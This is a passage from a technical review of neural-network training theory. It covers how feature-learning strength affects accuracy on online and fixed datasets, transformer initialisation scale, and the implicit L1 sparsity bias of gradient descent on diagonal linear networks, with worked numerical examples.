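where γ is the feature-learning strength. If the correct answer is 1, w has to reach (1 + γ)^(1/L). With four layers and γ = 0.01, that is 1.0025, so the weights hardly move. With γ = 10,000, it is about 10. The curvature of the loss at the solution is roughly 160,000 in the first case and 0.16 in the second. Gradient descent is unstable near a solution if the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the curvature, so the largest usable rate is about 0.00001 in the first case and about 12 in the second. A single rate for both would make the lazy model diverge or leave the other almost untrained. In general, the largest usable rate grows like γ² in the lazy regime and like γ^(2/L) when feature learning is strong, and the researchers found the same pattern in real networks.

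With the learning rate tuned, a convolutional network's accuracy on CIFAR-5M rose with feature-learning strength, then levelled off. Networks with strengths above 1 usually matched or beat the default if trained for long enough, but the gains eventually became marginal. The feature-learning networks also had a different loss curve over training time than the lazy networks, and increasing the strength beyond a threshold did not improve this curve further.

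Strong feature learning slows training. When it is very strong, the loss stays flat for a long stretch before it drops, sometimes in several steps. The hidden features already align with the labels during this stretch, even though the predictions have not yet improved. In the one-neuron model, with the largest usable learning rate, the length of the flat stretch grows with the strength γ like γ^(1 − 2/L), where L is the number of layers. With four layers, a hundredfold increase in γ makes it ten times longer. Networks that had not left the flat stretch when training ended were much less accurate, so an intermediate strength appeared to be best. Longer training removed this effect.

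Accuracy may level off because, past the threshold, strengthening feature learning further changes how training proceeds more than it changes what the network finally computes. Atanasov and colleagues compared the predictions of pairs of networks on unseen images. Two strongly feature-learning networks made similar predictions, as did two lazy ones, but a lazy network and a feature-learning one did not agree closely.

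The researchers measured how far each layer's weights moved, using three matrix norms, but did not measure sparsity. Two of the norms were the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values, and the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The nuclear norm plays the same role for low rank as the L1 norm does for sparsity. If stronger feature learning made the weight changes lower in rank, the nuclear norm would grow more slowly than the Frobenius norm. Both grew at the same rate, like γ^(1/L), so these measurements give no sign of a stronger low-rank preference.

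Online training also avoids the puzzle of why overparameterised networks generalise. Each example is new, so the loss on it is an estimate of the test loss, and the network has no fixed data set to interpolate. The experiments show that feature learning makes networks learn faster from a stream of data, but not which solution training selects when many fit the same examples.

### Repeated training on a fixed set

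Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026) studied that second situation in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*. They trained VGG-19 and ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and on the 50,000 of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They ran many combinations of multiplier and learning rate three times each, and kept only those for which all three runs exceeded 99% training accuracy. Low test accuracy therefore could not come from a failure to fit the training data, whereas it could in the experiments by Chizat and colleagues.

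Every network was most accurate at an intermediate strength of feature learning. In one case on CIFAR-100, the best test accuracy was 53.57% with the default multiplier of 1 and 59.76% with a multiplier of 1/16, which makes feature learning 16 times stronger. Even smaller multipliers lowered accuracy.

The choice of strength mattered more on harder tasks. Yeom and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures of ten dog breeds, with 8,000 images for training and 2,000 for testing. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and letting more of those numbers vary makes the images more diverse. As they went from 32 to 64 to 128 varying numbers, the best strength's advantage over the other settings grew.

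These runs used plain stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small batch of examples. The researchers left out image augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) to make near-perfect training accuracy possible. They also left out weight decay and learning-rate schedules. This keeps explicit penalties from confounding the results, but the best strength of feature learning may differ in ordinary training, which uses such techniques. Yeom and colleagues cite sparse features as a common explanation for the benefits of feature learning, but they did not measure sparsity or a weight norm in the image networks.

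### Over-alignment and over-fitting

To explain the intermediate optimum, Yeom and colleagues analysed a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons that sorts inputs into two classes. An input from the positive class is a fixed vector s plus random noise, and one from the negative class is −s plus noise. The best possible classifier sorts inputs by which side of the plane perpendicular to s they lie on. A smaller initialisation scale α gives stronger feature learning.

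From a small start, training has two phases:

1. The output is still close to zero and the loss barely falls. The neurons that will detect the positive class rotate towards the average of the positive training examples.
2. The neurons grow and the loss drops, but their directions stay almost the same.

A smaller α makes the first phase longer, because the weights take longer to grow large enough to affect the loss. The neurons then align more closely with the training average, and the remaining angle is roughly proportional to √α.

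The training average, however, differs from s because it includes noise. In their simulations, Yeom and colleagues used 50 examples with 128 inputs each, a signal of length 1.5 and noise of size 1 in every input. With about 25 positive examples, the noise in their average has a length of about √(128/25), or 2.3, so the average points about 56 degrees away from s. A network that aligned perfectly with this average would learn a direction containing more noise than signal.

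The analysis describes the possible outcomes as a cone of directions around the training average. The learned direction lies somewhere in this cone, and a smaller α makes the cone narrower. The test error above the lowest achievable level then splits into two parts:

- Over-alignment is the excess error of the best direction in the cone. It is zero if the cone is wide enough to contain s, and it grows as the cone shrinks around the training average.
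- Over-fitting is the additional error of the direction that the network actually learns, compared with the best one in the cone. A wide cone leaves more room for the network to fit the noise in individual examples.

In the simulations, decreasing α raised the first part and lowered the second, and their sum was smallest at an intermediate value.

The proof gives only an upper bound on over-fitting, and it relies on the strong assumption that any two training examples point in broadly similar directions if they are from the same class and broadly opposite directions if they are from different classes. The simulations did not impose this condition. Yeom and colleagues did not measure the corresponding angles in their image networks, so over-alignment is a plausible but untested explanation for the lower accuracy there. The proof is also not about sparsity, because s can have any number of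 non-zero entries.

### How much do fixed data and stopping rules explain?

The analysis predicts that the harm from strong feature learning disappears when data are plentiful. With 2,500 positive examples instead of 25, the noise in their average is ten times smaller, and the average points only about 9 degrees away from s. As the number of examples grows, the angle goes to zero, and so does the best α. This fits the online results, where stronger feature learning slowed training but did not reduce final accuracy.

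Yeom and colleagues also tested the effect of data by training the same five-layer convolutional network on training sets of different sizes. The theory bounds the best multiplier by a quantity proportional to 1/(n²h), where n is the number of training examples and h the width. If the best multiplier follows this bound, it falls by a factor of four when the training set doubles. The measured optima closely matched this prediction, so the best strength of feature learning increased with the size of the training set. This is better evidence for the role of data than a comparison between the two papers, which differ in many other ways.

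The stopping rule also affects the results, but it does not explain the drop in accuracy on fixed data. Short training runs lower the accuracy of networks with strong feature learning because their loss starts to fall late, as Atanasov and colleagues observed. Yeom and colleagues avoided this by requiring near-perfect training accuracy and reporting the highest test accuracy during 80 passes through the data, by which time every network's test accuracy had peaked. They also tried stopping at the lowest loss on a separate validation set. For ResNet-18 on the most varied dog images, with a multiplier of 1/64, this gave a test accuracy of 73.35%, compared with a peak of 76.62%, but the best multiplier stayed the same.

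The two papers seem to disagree partly because they use different defaults. According to Yeom and colleagues, a strength of γ under the maximal-update scaling corresponds to a multiplier of 1/(γ√h), where h is the number of neurons in the final hidden layer. If h is 512, a multiplier of 1 corresponds to a strength of only about 0.04, and a multiplier of 1/16 to about 0.7. The conversion is rough for networks with many different layers, but it suggests that the optimum on fixed data can lie close to the default strength of 1 in the online experiments. On this reading, both papers find that networks much lazier than the maximal-update default lose accuracy, but they differ about strengths far above it.

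Neither group trained the same networks both online and on a fixed set, so the size of each effect remains uncertain. Still, Atanasov and colleagues contrast their results with several earlier offline studies, including the one by Petrini and colleagues, in which accuracy fell at large strengths. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) also concludes that intermediate regimes can generalise best, depending on the task. The evidence therefore supports the limited claim that a network needs enough feature learning, but that too much can reduce accuracy, and how much is too much depends on the amount of data.

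### When features change without becoming more useful

The strength of feature learning describes how much a network's features change, which need not match how much they help. Göring and colleagues propose measuring the benefit directly by comparing the network with its own starting features. For a training set of m examples, they define the feature-learning gap as

gap(m) = test error of the kernel method − test error of the trained network

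The kernel method uses the NTK of the untrained network and learns from the same examples. A positive gap means that the network benefited from changing its features.

On a staircase function, the gap in test error between a fully connected network and its NTK became very large after about 1,000 training examples. On CIFAR-10, a wide ResNet and its NTK had similar test errors up to about 10,000 examples. Göring and colleagues explain the difference by how well the initial kernel suits each task. The NTK of a convolutional network favours smooth patterns within small regions of an image, which help a lot in distinguishing the classes in CIFAR-10. The NTK of a fully connected network is not similarly suited to a staircase function.

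Differences in method and training set size may explain why the CIFAR-10 result seems to conflict with the 30-point gap that Chizat and colleagues found. Chizat and colleagues trained their lazy networks by gradient descent, and the networks were still far from fitting the data when training stopped. Göring and colleagues instead computed the kernel solution directly. The two methods also performed alike on training sets smaller than the full 50,000 images. Together, the results suggest that feature learning contributes little to accuracy on CIFAR-10 when data are scarce, and that the 30-point gap overstates its contribution on the full set.

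Göring and colleagues tested whether the strength of feature learning predicts how useful the features are. They measured how much the NTK changed during training, calculated as 1 minus a normalised similarity between the initial and final kernels. They compared networks trained on true labels with networks trained on shuffled ones. A network cannot learn to predict shuffled labels for new inputs, so a measure of useful features should be much lower for networks trained on them. On CIFAR-10, the kernel change did not distinguish the two cases.

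On the staircase function, it did at first. The change increased at around 3,000 examples with true labels but not with shuffled ones. The researchers then multiplied the network's output by 100, which normally makes training lazier. The difference between true and shuffled labels disappeared, but the test error stayed about the same.

The rescaling test is stronger evidence than the comparison of labels because it directly addresses whether a larger kernel change helps when the labels stay the same, which Atanasov and Yeom also tested. The comparison of labels shows only that a large kernel change is not sufficient for good predictions. This is unsurprising, since a network may also have to change its features to memorise random labels. The rescaling test used AdamW, with which the output multiplier is an unreliable control of laziness, but Göring and colleagues measured the kernel itself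 rather than relying on the multiplier. They also used weight decay, so an explicit penalty may have helped to keep the test error low.

One of Göring and colleagues' measures is close to a measure of sparsity, though they did not measure an L1 norm. For each feature, it gives the share of a hidden dimension devoted to that feature, from 0 to 1. They applied it to networks with 2,000 neurons per layer, trained on 20,000 examples of a staircase function that depends on eight of its 30 inputs. In the first layer of the network trained on true labels, most values were near zero and a few were larger, for the important inputs, which is consistent with the sparsity explanation. In the last hidden layer, however, that network's values were widely spread, while those of the network trained on shuffled labels were mostly zero. The test loss was 0.0000002 with true labels and 6.4 with shuffled labels.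 Sparse hidden features therefore don't guarantee good predictions, and a network can predict almost perfectly without them in its last hidden layer.

A different measure did track test error closely. It counted how many of the most important features in the last hidden layer were needed to approximate the true target function. When Göring and colleagues applied the same count to the function the network had learned, it did not distinguish true labels from shuffled ones. The usefulness of features depends on how they relate to the task, and the successful count requires knowing the target function, so it cannot explain generalisation from the network alone.

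*Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (Chou, Le and colleagues) raises a related objection to placing all networks on a single line from lazy to rich. It studies the shapes that a network's hidden activity forms for each category of input. As the network learns, these shapes become easier to separate, and how they change reveals different stages and strategies of learning. Two networks could therefore change their features by the same amount but learn in different ways.

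### Transformers and language models

The image experiments don't show whether stronger feature learning helps large language models. These models are usually trained on most of their text only once, so their training resembles the online case. The evidence comes mainly from changing the initial weights or the scaling of layers, and these changes affect more than feature learning.

*Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (Hang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers with 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters from different initialisation scales. The initial weights in each layer had a typical size of d^(−g), where d is the number of inputs to the layer. The standard choice is g = 0.5, and raising g to 1 makes the initial weights about 45 times smaller in a layer with 2,048 inputs.

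The smaller start lowered the validation loss at every model size, but the benefit shrank from about 0.05 for the smallest model to 0.003 for the largest. Hang and colleagues traced this to two features of the architecture:

- Normalisation layers divide each hidden vector by its typical size, after adding a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. With the smaller start, the mean squared entry of a vector is about 0.00000024, far below the usual constant of 0.00001. The constant then dominates, and the normalised vector is only about 15% of its intended size.
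- Transformers tend to direct a large share of their attention to the first word or symbol of a text, whether or not it is relevant. The smaller start made this worse.

In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a much smaller constant lowered the loss by about 0.038 with the small start but only 0.001 with the standard one. Adding gates that control each attention head's output lowered it by a further 0.047 with the small start and 0.004 with the standard one.

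With both changes in place, the advantage of the small start persisted as models grew. Hang and colleagues estimate that it helped about as much as making the model 79% larger. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 22.47% to 24.98%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 2.70% to 7.60%, while on SocialIQA, which tests reasoning about social situations, it barely changed. Text prediction improved most for words of moderate to high difficulty, which often depend on the earlier context. For most other words, it improved only slightly or got worse.

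Here too the loss was lowest at an intermediate g, and it rose again when g exceeded 1. The reason is specific to transformers, in which each layer adds an update to a running vector that begins as the representation of the input. Before training, the combined size of the updates is about d^(1 − g) times that of the starting vector. With d = 2,048, this ratio is 45 for the standard start, 1 for g = 1 and 0.02 for g = 1.5. At g = 1.5 the untrained network therefore passes its input through almost unchanged, which harms early training. Over-alignment, by contrast, comes from a finite training set.

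Earlier studies of small initialisation had similar results. *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization* (2025) reports that small initialisation makes models favour reasoning tasks. *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2025) found that small initial weights with strong weight decay consistently outperformed large initial weights with weak decay, across tasks and amounts of data. *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs* (2025) reports that adjusting both settings also helped language models of several sizes. Because the last two papers changed both settings together, the improvement may come from weight decay, which is an explicit penalty, instead of the implicit bias.

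A second line of evidence concerns depth. *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared rules for scaling transformers with many layers. In a model with L layers, some rules multiply each layer's update by 1/√L and others by 1/L. With 1/√L, each layer stays close to its linear approximation as L grows, while 1/L requires every layer to change substantially. This resembles the difference between the NTK and mean-field scalings for width. Dey and colleagues call the 1/L rule CompleteP because it keeps feature learning complete in all layers.

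They trained models with up to 1.9 billion parameters on 20 tokens of text per parameter. Compared with the maximal-update scaling, which adjusts for width but not depth, CompleteP needed 11.8% less computation to reach the same loss in models of the best shape and 34.4% less in models with 179 layers. Simon and colleagues cite this work as evidence that lazy and feature-learning transformers reach qualitatively different solutions. It is weaker evidence that feature learning itself produced the savings, because CompleteP was also the only rule for which the best learning rate stayed the same from 2 to 128 layers. The researchers tuned the settings on shallow models and reused them on deep ones, so the other rules probably lost some performance to poor tuning. They did not measure sparsity in this comparison.

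Hang and colleagues measured the stable rank of the weight matrices, which is related to low rank. It is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It is close to 1 if a single direction dominates and larger if many directions contribute. With the small start, the stable rank fell steeply early in training, as the rows of the matrices lined up along a few shared directions, and then rose again as the model learned more varied ones. With the standard start, it began high and declined slowly. Hang and colleagues suggest that the early simple phase leads the model to learn a few general rules before it learns exceptions. They did not test this by preventing the simple phase while keeping the small start. Because the stable rank rose again, the models did not stay at the lowest stable rank they reached, so any bias towards simplicity concerns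 the order in which they learn as much as the solution they reach.

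## Why does training products of weights favour sparse solutions?

If a model's coefficients are products of trainable weights, gradient descent changes each weight at a rate proportional to the other weights in its product. Larger weights therefore grow faster. When all the weights start close to zero, a few coefficients become large enough to fit the data while the others have barely moved. For diagonal linear networks, Woodworth and colleagues derived the exact penalty that training implicitly minimises at every initialisation scale, including those between the L1 and L2 limits.

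### A linear model with two weights per coefficient

A diagonal linear network is a linear model in which each coefficient is a product of trainable weights. In the two-layer version, each input xᵢ feeds its own hidden neuron, which multiplies it by a weight uᵢ. The output layer multiplies the result by vᵢ and sums over the neurons. There is no nonlinearity, so the prediction is β · x with coefficients βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. The network is called diagonal because its weight matrices have non-zero entries only on the diagonal.

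Woodworth and colleagues write each coefficient as a difference of two squares instead:

βᵢ = pᵢ² − qᵢ²

All the weights pᵢ and qᵢ start at the initialisation scale α. The squares then cancel, so every coefficient starts at zero and can become positive or negative. Since p² − q² = (p + q)(p − q), this is still a product of two weights, with one factor starting at 2α and the other at zero. Gradient descent with very small steps follows the same path in both forms, but at a different speed.

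### Weights that grow by multiplication

Take half the sum of squared errors as the loss, and let gᵢ be the rate at which it changes with the coefficient βᵢ. This is the sum, over the training examples, of the error (prediction minus correct answer) times the input xᵢ. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps, the chain rule gives

dpᵢ/dt = −2gᵢpᵢ  and  dqᵢ/dt = 2gᵢqᵢ

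Each weight changes at a rate proportional to its own size, like money that earns compound interest. Let sᵢ be the total of −gᵢ accumulated over training, which measures how strongly the data have pulled on coefficient i. Then

pᵢ = α exp(2sᵢ)  and  qᵢ = α exp(−2sᵢ)

βᵢ = α² [exp(4sᵢ) − exp(−4sᵢ)] = 2α² sinh(4sᵢ)

In an ordinary linear model that starts at zero, each coefficient equals its pull sᵢ, so a coefficient with twice the pull ends up twice as large. In the diagonal network, doubling the pull squares the factor by which the weight grows.

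The rate of change of the coefficient itself shows how α controls this behaviour:

dβᵢ/dt = −4gᵢ √(βᵢ² + 4α⁴)

If α is large compared with the coefficients, the square root is close to 2α² for all of them, so they move as they would in an ordinary linear model, only faster. If α is small, the square root is close to |βᵢ| once a coefficient has started to grow, so larger coefficients change faster for the same error. The factor 4√(βᵢ² + 4α⁴) is also the weight that the neural tangent kernel (NTK) gives to input i. The kernel therefore stays nearly constant for large α, which is lazy training, and changes substantially for small α. In this model, feature learning rescales the existing inputs without creating new ones.

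### From growth to a penalty

Because gᵢ is a sum over training examples, so is the accumulated pull. If cₙ is the accumulated error on example n, with its sign reversed, then sᵢ is the sum of cₙ times the example's i-th input. Inverting the formula for βᵢ gives

arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²) = 4sᵢ = 4 × sum over examples of [ cₙ × i-th input of example n ]

The values arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²), taken together as a vector, are therefore a weighted sum of the training inputs.

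The same condition identifies the solution with the smallest penalty. Suppose Q is a strictly convex penalty and β minimises it among all the coefficient vectors that fit the data. The gradient of Q at β must then be a weighted sum of the training inputs. If it were not, some small change to β would lower Q without changing any training prediction. Conversely, a fitting solution that meets this condition is the unique minimiser. Gradient flow therefore selects the fitting solution that minimises the penalty whose gradient is arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²). Integrating gives

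Q(β) = sum over i of [ βᵢ arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²) − √(βᵢ² + 4α⁴) + 2α² ]

There is no need to calculate the accumulated errors cₙ, which would require following the whole of training.

The two limits follow from the shape of arcsinh:

- For large α, βᵢ/2α² is small and arcsinh is almost linear. The gradient is about βᵢ/2α², so the penalty is about βᵢ²/4α² for each coefficient. Minimising it minimises the L2 norm.
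- For small α, arcsinh grows like a logarithm. The gradient has size ln(1/α²) + ln|βᵢ| for a non-zero coefficient. As α shrinks, the first term dominates, and it is the same for every coefficient. A penalty with the same slope everywhere is an L1 penalty.

The derivation assumes that training takes infinitely small steps (gradient flow) and reaches zero error. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, removed both assumptions for networks of any depth whose layers start with equal weights. They proved that gradient descent with finite steps converges to a fitting solution if the steps are below a bound. That solution minimises the same kind of penalty, but with a slightly different initialisation scale. The difference is at most proportional to the largest step, so the effect does not depend on infinitely small steps.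 Large steps and noise can change the effective scale more.

### An example with two coefficients

Suppose the only training example has inputs (2, 1) and correct answer 2, so a solution that fits it must satisfy 2β₁ + β₂ = 2. The solution with the smallest L2 norm is (0.8, 0.4), and the one with the smallest L1 norm is (1, 0).

The error on this example pulls on β₁ exactly twice as hard as on β₂, because the first input is twice as large. The result of training therefore satisfies

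arcsinh(β₁/2α²) = 2 arcsinh(β₂/2α²)

Together with 2β₁ + β₂ = 2, this determines the solution for every α:

| α² | β₁ | β₂ | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 1.19 |
| 0.005 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 1.03 |
| 0.00005 | 0.996 | 0.007 | 1.004 |
| Limit of 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With α² = 0.005, all the weights start at about 0.071. During training, p₁ grows 14-fold to 0.98, while p₂ grows 3.7-fold to 0.26. The pull on p₁ is twice as strong, so its growth factor is the square of p₂'s. Squaring the weights widens the gap again and gives coefficients of 0.97 and 0.07.

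For smaller α, p₁ has to grow from α to about 1 to fit the data, a factor of 1/α. In the same time, p₂ grows by the square root of that factor and reaches √α, so the second coefficient, β₂, is about α. It becomes exactly zero only in the limit as α goes to zero, so for any positive α the solution is sparse only in the sense that most coefficients are small.

The model can express the same functions as an ordinary linear model, so an L1 bias doesn't require a nonlinear network or a model that can't represent dense solutions.

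### How small must the initial weights be?

Woodworth and colleagues proved that α only has to be moderately large to reach the L2 limit, growing as a power of the desired accuracy. Reaching the L1 limit can require an extremely small α, because the penalty approaches the L1 norm only logarithmically as α shrinks.

For small α, the penalty per unit of |βᵢ| is about ln(1/α²) + ln|βᵢ| − 1. An L1 penalty is the same for every unit, but this one is lower for small coefficients, so it discourages spreading the weight across them less than L1 would. For a vector with one coefficient of 1 and a vector with 100 coefficients of 0.1, the penalties per unit differ by ln 10, or about 2.3. With α = 0.01, they are 8.2 and 5.9, a difference of 39%. Reducing the difference to 10% requires α to be about 0.000002, and reducing it to 1% requires about 10⁻⁵¹.

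Woodworth and colleagues showed that for the penalty to match the L1 norm for all vectors at once, α must shrink exponentially as the tolerated relative error gets smaller. They suggest that this is why it was hard to demonstrate the limit in earlier experiments on related matrix problems.

Increasing the width makes the L1 limit even harder to reach. Woodworth and colleagues analysed a version in which each coefficient is a sum of k products, with random initial weights of typical size α. If the initial coefficients shrink towards zero as k grows, α²k/2 replaces α² in the penalty. With ten million products per coefficient and initial weights of about 0.001, the coefficients start at only about 0.003, but α²k/2 is 5, so the penalty is close to the L2 penalty for coefficients of ordinary size. A wide model can therefore be lazy even when its weights and initial output are small.

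For a given data set, the outlook may be much better than the worst case. Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, proved matching upper and lower bounds on the distance between the trained solution and the L1 solution, assuming that the L1 solution is unique. In a two-layer network, this distance shrinks in proportion to

α^(2(1 − ρ))

where ρ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that depends on the data. To find it, consider all the changes to the L1 solution that leave the training predictions as they are. Each one may reduce the L1 norm of the coefficients that were non-zero, but it adds to the L1 norm of those that were zero. The largest possible ratio of reduction to addition is ρ. A value near 1 means that some other fitting solution has almost the same L1 norm.

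In the example, lowering β₁ by 1 requires raising β₂ by 2, so ρ = 1/2 and the distance shrinks in proportion to α, as the table shows. If the inputs change to (1.1, 1) and the answer to 1.1, the L1 solution is still (1, 0), but (0, 1.1) also fits with only a slightly larger L1 norm, and ρ rises to 0.91. Reducing β₂ to 0.01 then requires an α of about 10⁻¹¹, compared with about 0.01 for the original inputs.

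### Deeper networks approach the L1 solution faster

A network with D layers can use βᵢ = pᵢᴰ − qᵢᴰ. For D ≥ 3, Woodworth and colleagues again found an exact penalty. It has the same two limits as in the two-layer case, but depth changes how quickly the penalty approaches them.

The reason is that growth is now faster than exponential. With three layers, the weight pᵢ grows in proportion to pᵢ², and solving the gradient flow gives

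1/pᵢ = 1/α − 3sᵢ

With three layers, the weight stays close to α for most of the waiting time, then grows rapidly as 3sᵢ approaches 1/α. In the example with inputs (2, 1), suppose α = 0.01. When p₁ reaches 1, p₂ has received half as much pull and has grown only from 0.01 to about 0.02. With two layers, p₂ would have reached 0.1. The second coefficient is therefore about 0.000008 with three layers and 0.01 with two.

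Matt and Stöger proved that, with three or more layers, the distance to the L1 solution shrinks in proportion to αᴰ, whatever the value of ρ. The data affect only the constant in front, although it becomes large as ρ approaches 1. The formulas give these initialisation scales for reducing β₂ to 0.01:

| Inputs of the training example | ρ | α with two layers | α with three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
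| (2, 1) | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| (1.1, 1) | 0.91 | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.024 |

The advantage of depth is therefore largest when several solutions have similar L1 norms. Matt and Stöger found that noise creates this situation. They simulated problems with 300 coefficients, five of them non-zero, and 60 training examples. Without noise, the L1 solution recovered the five coefficients. With noise, it needed many more non-zero coefficients to fit the data exactly, and ρ rose close to 1. At a noise level of 3%, two-layer networks estimated the true coefficients less accurately than the L1 solution, even with α² = 10⁻⁷. Networks with three or more layers matched its accuracy from larger starting values. The simulations computed the limit of training with an equivalent procedure on the coefficients, so they test the effect of the penalty but not the difficulty of training the weights.

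Small initial weights slow training because the gradient is zero at the point where all the weights are zero. The time spent near that point grows like ln(1/α) with two layers and like 1/α with three. Reducing α from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore doubles that time with two layers and makes it 100 times longer with three. Deeper networks don't need initial weights as small, but each further reduction adds more training time. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that the best choice may be the largest α that still generalises.

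### The starting direction can select different features

So far, every weight has started at the same size. If the sizes differ, their effect on the solution depends on α and the number of layers. In the two-layer example with inputs (2, 1), suppose the weights for β₂ start twice as large as those for β₁. For large α, training now reaches (0.5, 1) instead of (0.8, 0.4), because the L2 penalty now multiplies β₂² by a quarter. For α close to zero, training still reaches (1, 0). Woodworth and colleagues proved that, with two layers, the relative sizes of the initial weights make no difference in the L1 limit.

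With three layers, the relative sizes of the starting weights can change which solution training finds. Suppose the weights for β₂ start at 3α and those for β₁ at α. By the formula for three-layer growth, p₂ shoots up when s₂ reaches 1/(9α). At that point s₁ is 2/(9α), but it must reach 3/(9α) before p₁ shoots up. The second coefficient therefore grows first, and training ends near (0, 2). This solution is just as sparse as (1, 0), but its L1 norm is twice as large and it relies on the other input. With two layers, the time to grow depends on the logarithm of the starting size, so a threefold head start becomes negligible as α shrinks.

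*Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. As the initial weights shrink to zero in a fixed direction, training minimises a modified L1 norm in which each coefficient has its own penalty per unit, which may differ between positive and negative values. These penalties depend on the starting direction in deep networks and on the architecture in two-layer networks. For example, writing one coefficient of a two-layer network as 2uv and the others as uv halves that coefficient's penalty.

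The proof follows training through a series of stages:

1. All the coefficients are close to zero, so the errors stay almost constant. Each coefficient's weights grow at a speed set by how strongly its input correlates with the errors, and have to cover a distance set by where they started.
2. The coefficient with the shortest travel time becomes large. The loss then drops quickly to the lowest value that this coefficient can achieve.
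3. The errors have now changed, so the other coefficients continue to grow at new speeds. When the next one becomes large, training refits all the active coefficients together, but none of them can change sign.

The stages repeat until the model fits the data, and a later stage can remove an input that an earlier one added. One example in the paper has four inputs and two training points: (1, 0.5, 0.7, 0) with answer 1, and (0.5, 1, 0.1, 0.7) with answer 0. If all the coefficients have equal penalties, β₁ becomes active first and reaches 0.8. It returns to zero when β₃ becomes active, and the final solution uses only β₃ = 1.43 and β₄ = −0.20. If the penalty on β₁ is half that on the others, β₁ stays active and training ends with β₁ = 1.0 and β₄ = −0.71.

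Both solutions have two non-zero coefficients, but they would make different predictions for most new inputs. A bias towards sparsity therefore does not by itself determine how well a network generalises. The implicit penalties must also favour the right coefficients. The theorem also applies only in the limit where the initial weights approach zero. To approximate this limit, Zhao and colleagues started an experiment at a scale of 10⁻⁶⁰ and used high-precision arithmetic.

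### Weight decay on the factors is an explicit L1 penalty

The same parameterisation gives an L1 penalty in a simpler way if training includes weight decay. For a coefficient β = uv, the smallest possible penalty is

minimum of (u² + v²)/2 subject to uv = β  =  |β|

This holds because (u² + v²)/2 is never smaller than |uv|, and equals it when u and v have the same size. For β = 4, the factors 2 and 2 have a penalty of 4, while 4 and 1 have a penalty of 8.5. Summed over all the coefficients, the smallest possible L2 penalty on the factors is therefore an L1 penalty on their products. *Hadamard Langevin dynamics for sampling the l1-prior* (2024) credits Hoff (2017) with one of the first uses of this substitution.

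Kolb, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Smoothing the Edges* that the two problems are equivalent for any loss, including that of a nonlinear network in which only some of the weights have this form. Each local minimum of the problem with factors corresponds to a local minimum of the problem with the L1 penalty, and vice versa, so the factors don't create additional local minima in which training could get stuck. Using factors helps in practice because the penalty on them is smooth, whereas the L1 norm has a kink at zero, which ordinary gradient descent handles badly.

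This effect does not require extra parameters. Kolb and colleagues also list the substitution β = v|v|, which uses one weight for each coefficient. Since v² = |β|, weight decay on v is again an L1 penalty on β. They conclude that sparsity comes from how the parameterisation changes the curvature of the loss, not from the number of parameters.

With D factors, the smallest average of their squares is |β|^(2/D), which is the L1 penalty for D = 2 but favours sparsity more strongly for larger D. The implicit bias behaves differently, since training from small equal weights leads to the L1 solution at every depth. A small data set with three inputs shows the difference:

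| Training example | Inputs | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0.45) | 1 |
| B | (0, 1, 0.45) | 1 |

The solution (1, 1, 0) fits both examples with an L1 norm of 2. The solution (0, 0, 2.22) uses only one input, but its L1 norm is 2.22. A three-layer network trained without weight decay from very small equal weights ends near (1, 1, 0). With weight decay, the penalty for each coefficient is proportional to |β|^(2/3), which adds up to 2 for (1, 1, 0) and 1.70 for (0, 0, 2.22). As the decay strength approaches zero, the best solution is therefore (0, 0, 2.22). Gradient descent may not find it, because (1, 1, 0) is a local minimum of this penalty.

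Even with two layers, the implicit bias is not a form of weight decay. In an ordinary linear model, gradient descent finds the fitting solution whose weights are closest to their starting values, but this rule fails for the two-layer model. Woodworth and colleagues calculated the penalty that the rule would imply. It has the same L1 and L2 limits as the true penalty but differs in between. It also approaches the L1 norm much faster as α shrinks, so the rule would overestimate how sparse the trained solution is.

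The implicit bias also depends on the initialisation scale, whereas the minimum of a loss with weight decay does not.

### With logistic loss, training time matters as much as scale

The results for gradient flow above assume squared loss, which reaches zero at finite weights. Classifiers usually use the logistic loss or its extension to many classes, cross-entropy. These losses keep falling as the classifier becomes more confident in the correct classes, but never reach zero. Once a classifier with two classes gets every training example right, gradient descent keeps increasing the weights, and the coefficients grow without limit. Their direction converges, however, and determines how the classifier divides the inputs.

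The implicit bias then concerns the margin, the smallest amount by which the model's output is on the correct side of zero for any training example. Training may favour the coefficient vector with the smallest L1 norm or the smallest L2 norm among those with a margin of at least 1. *Minor First, Major Last* (2026) summarises the earlier result that two-layer diagonal networks approach the direction of the vector with the smallest L1 norm, provided that their direction converges.

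Unlike with squared loss, this happens from any finite initialisation scale if training continues forever, because the weights keep growing and eventually become much larger than their initial values. For D layers, the limit involves a penalty with the power 2/D, as it does with weight decay, though training may reach a stationary point of that penalty rather than its minimum.

Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, asked how long training has to continue. They used the exponential loss, which behaves like the logistic loss when predictions are confident, and let training stop when the loss reaches a value ε. For large α, the result depends on the ratio

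μ = αᴰ ÷ ln(1/ε)

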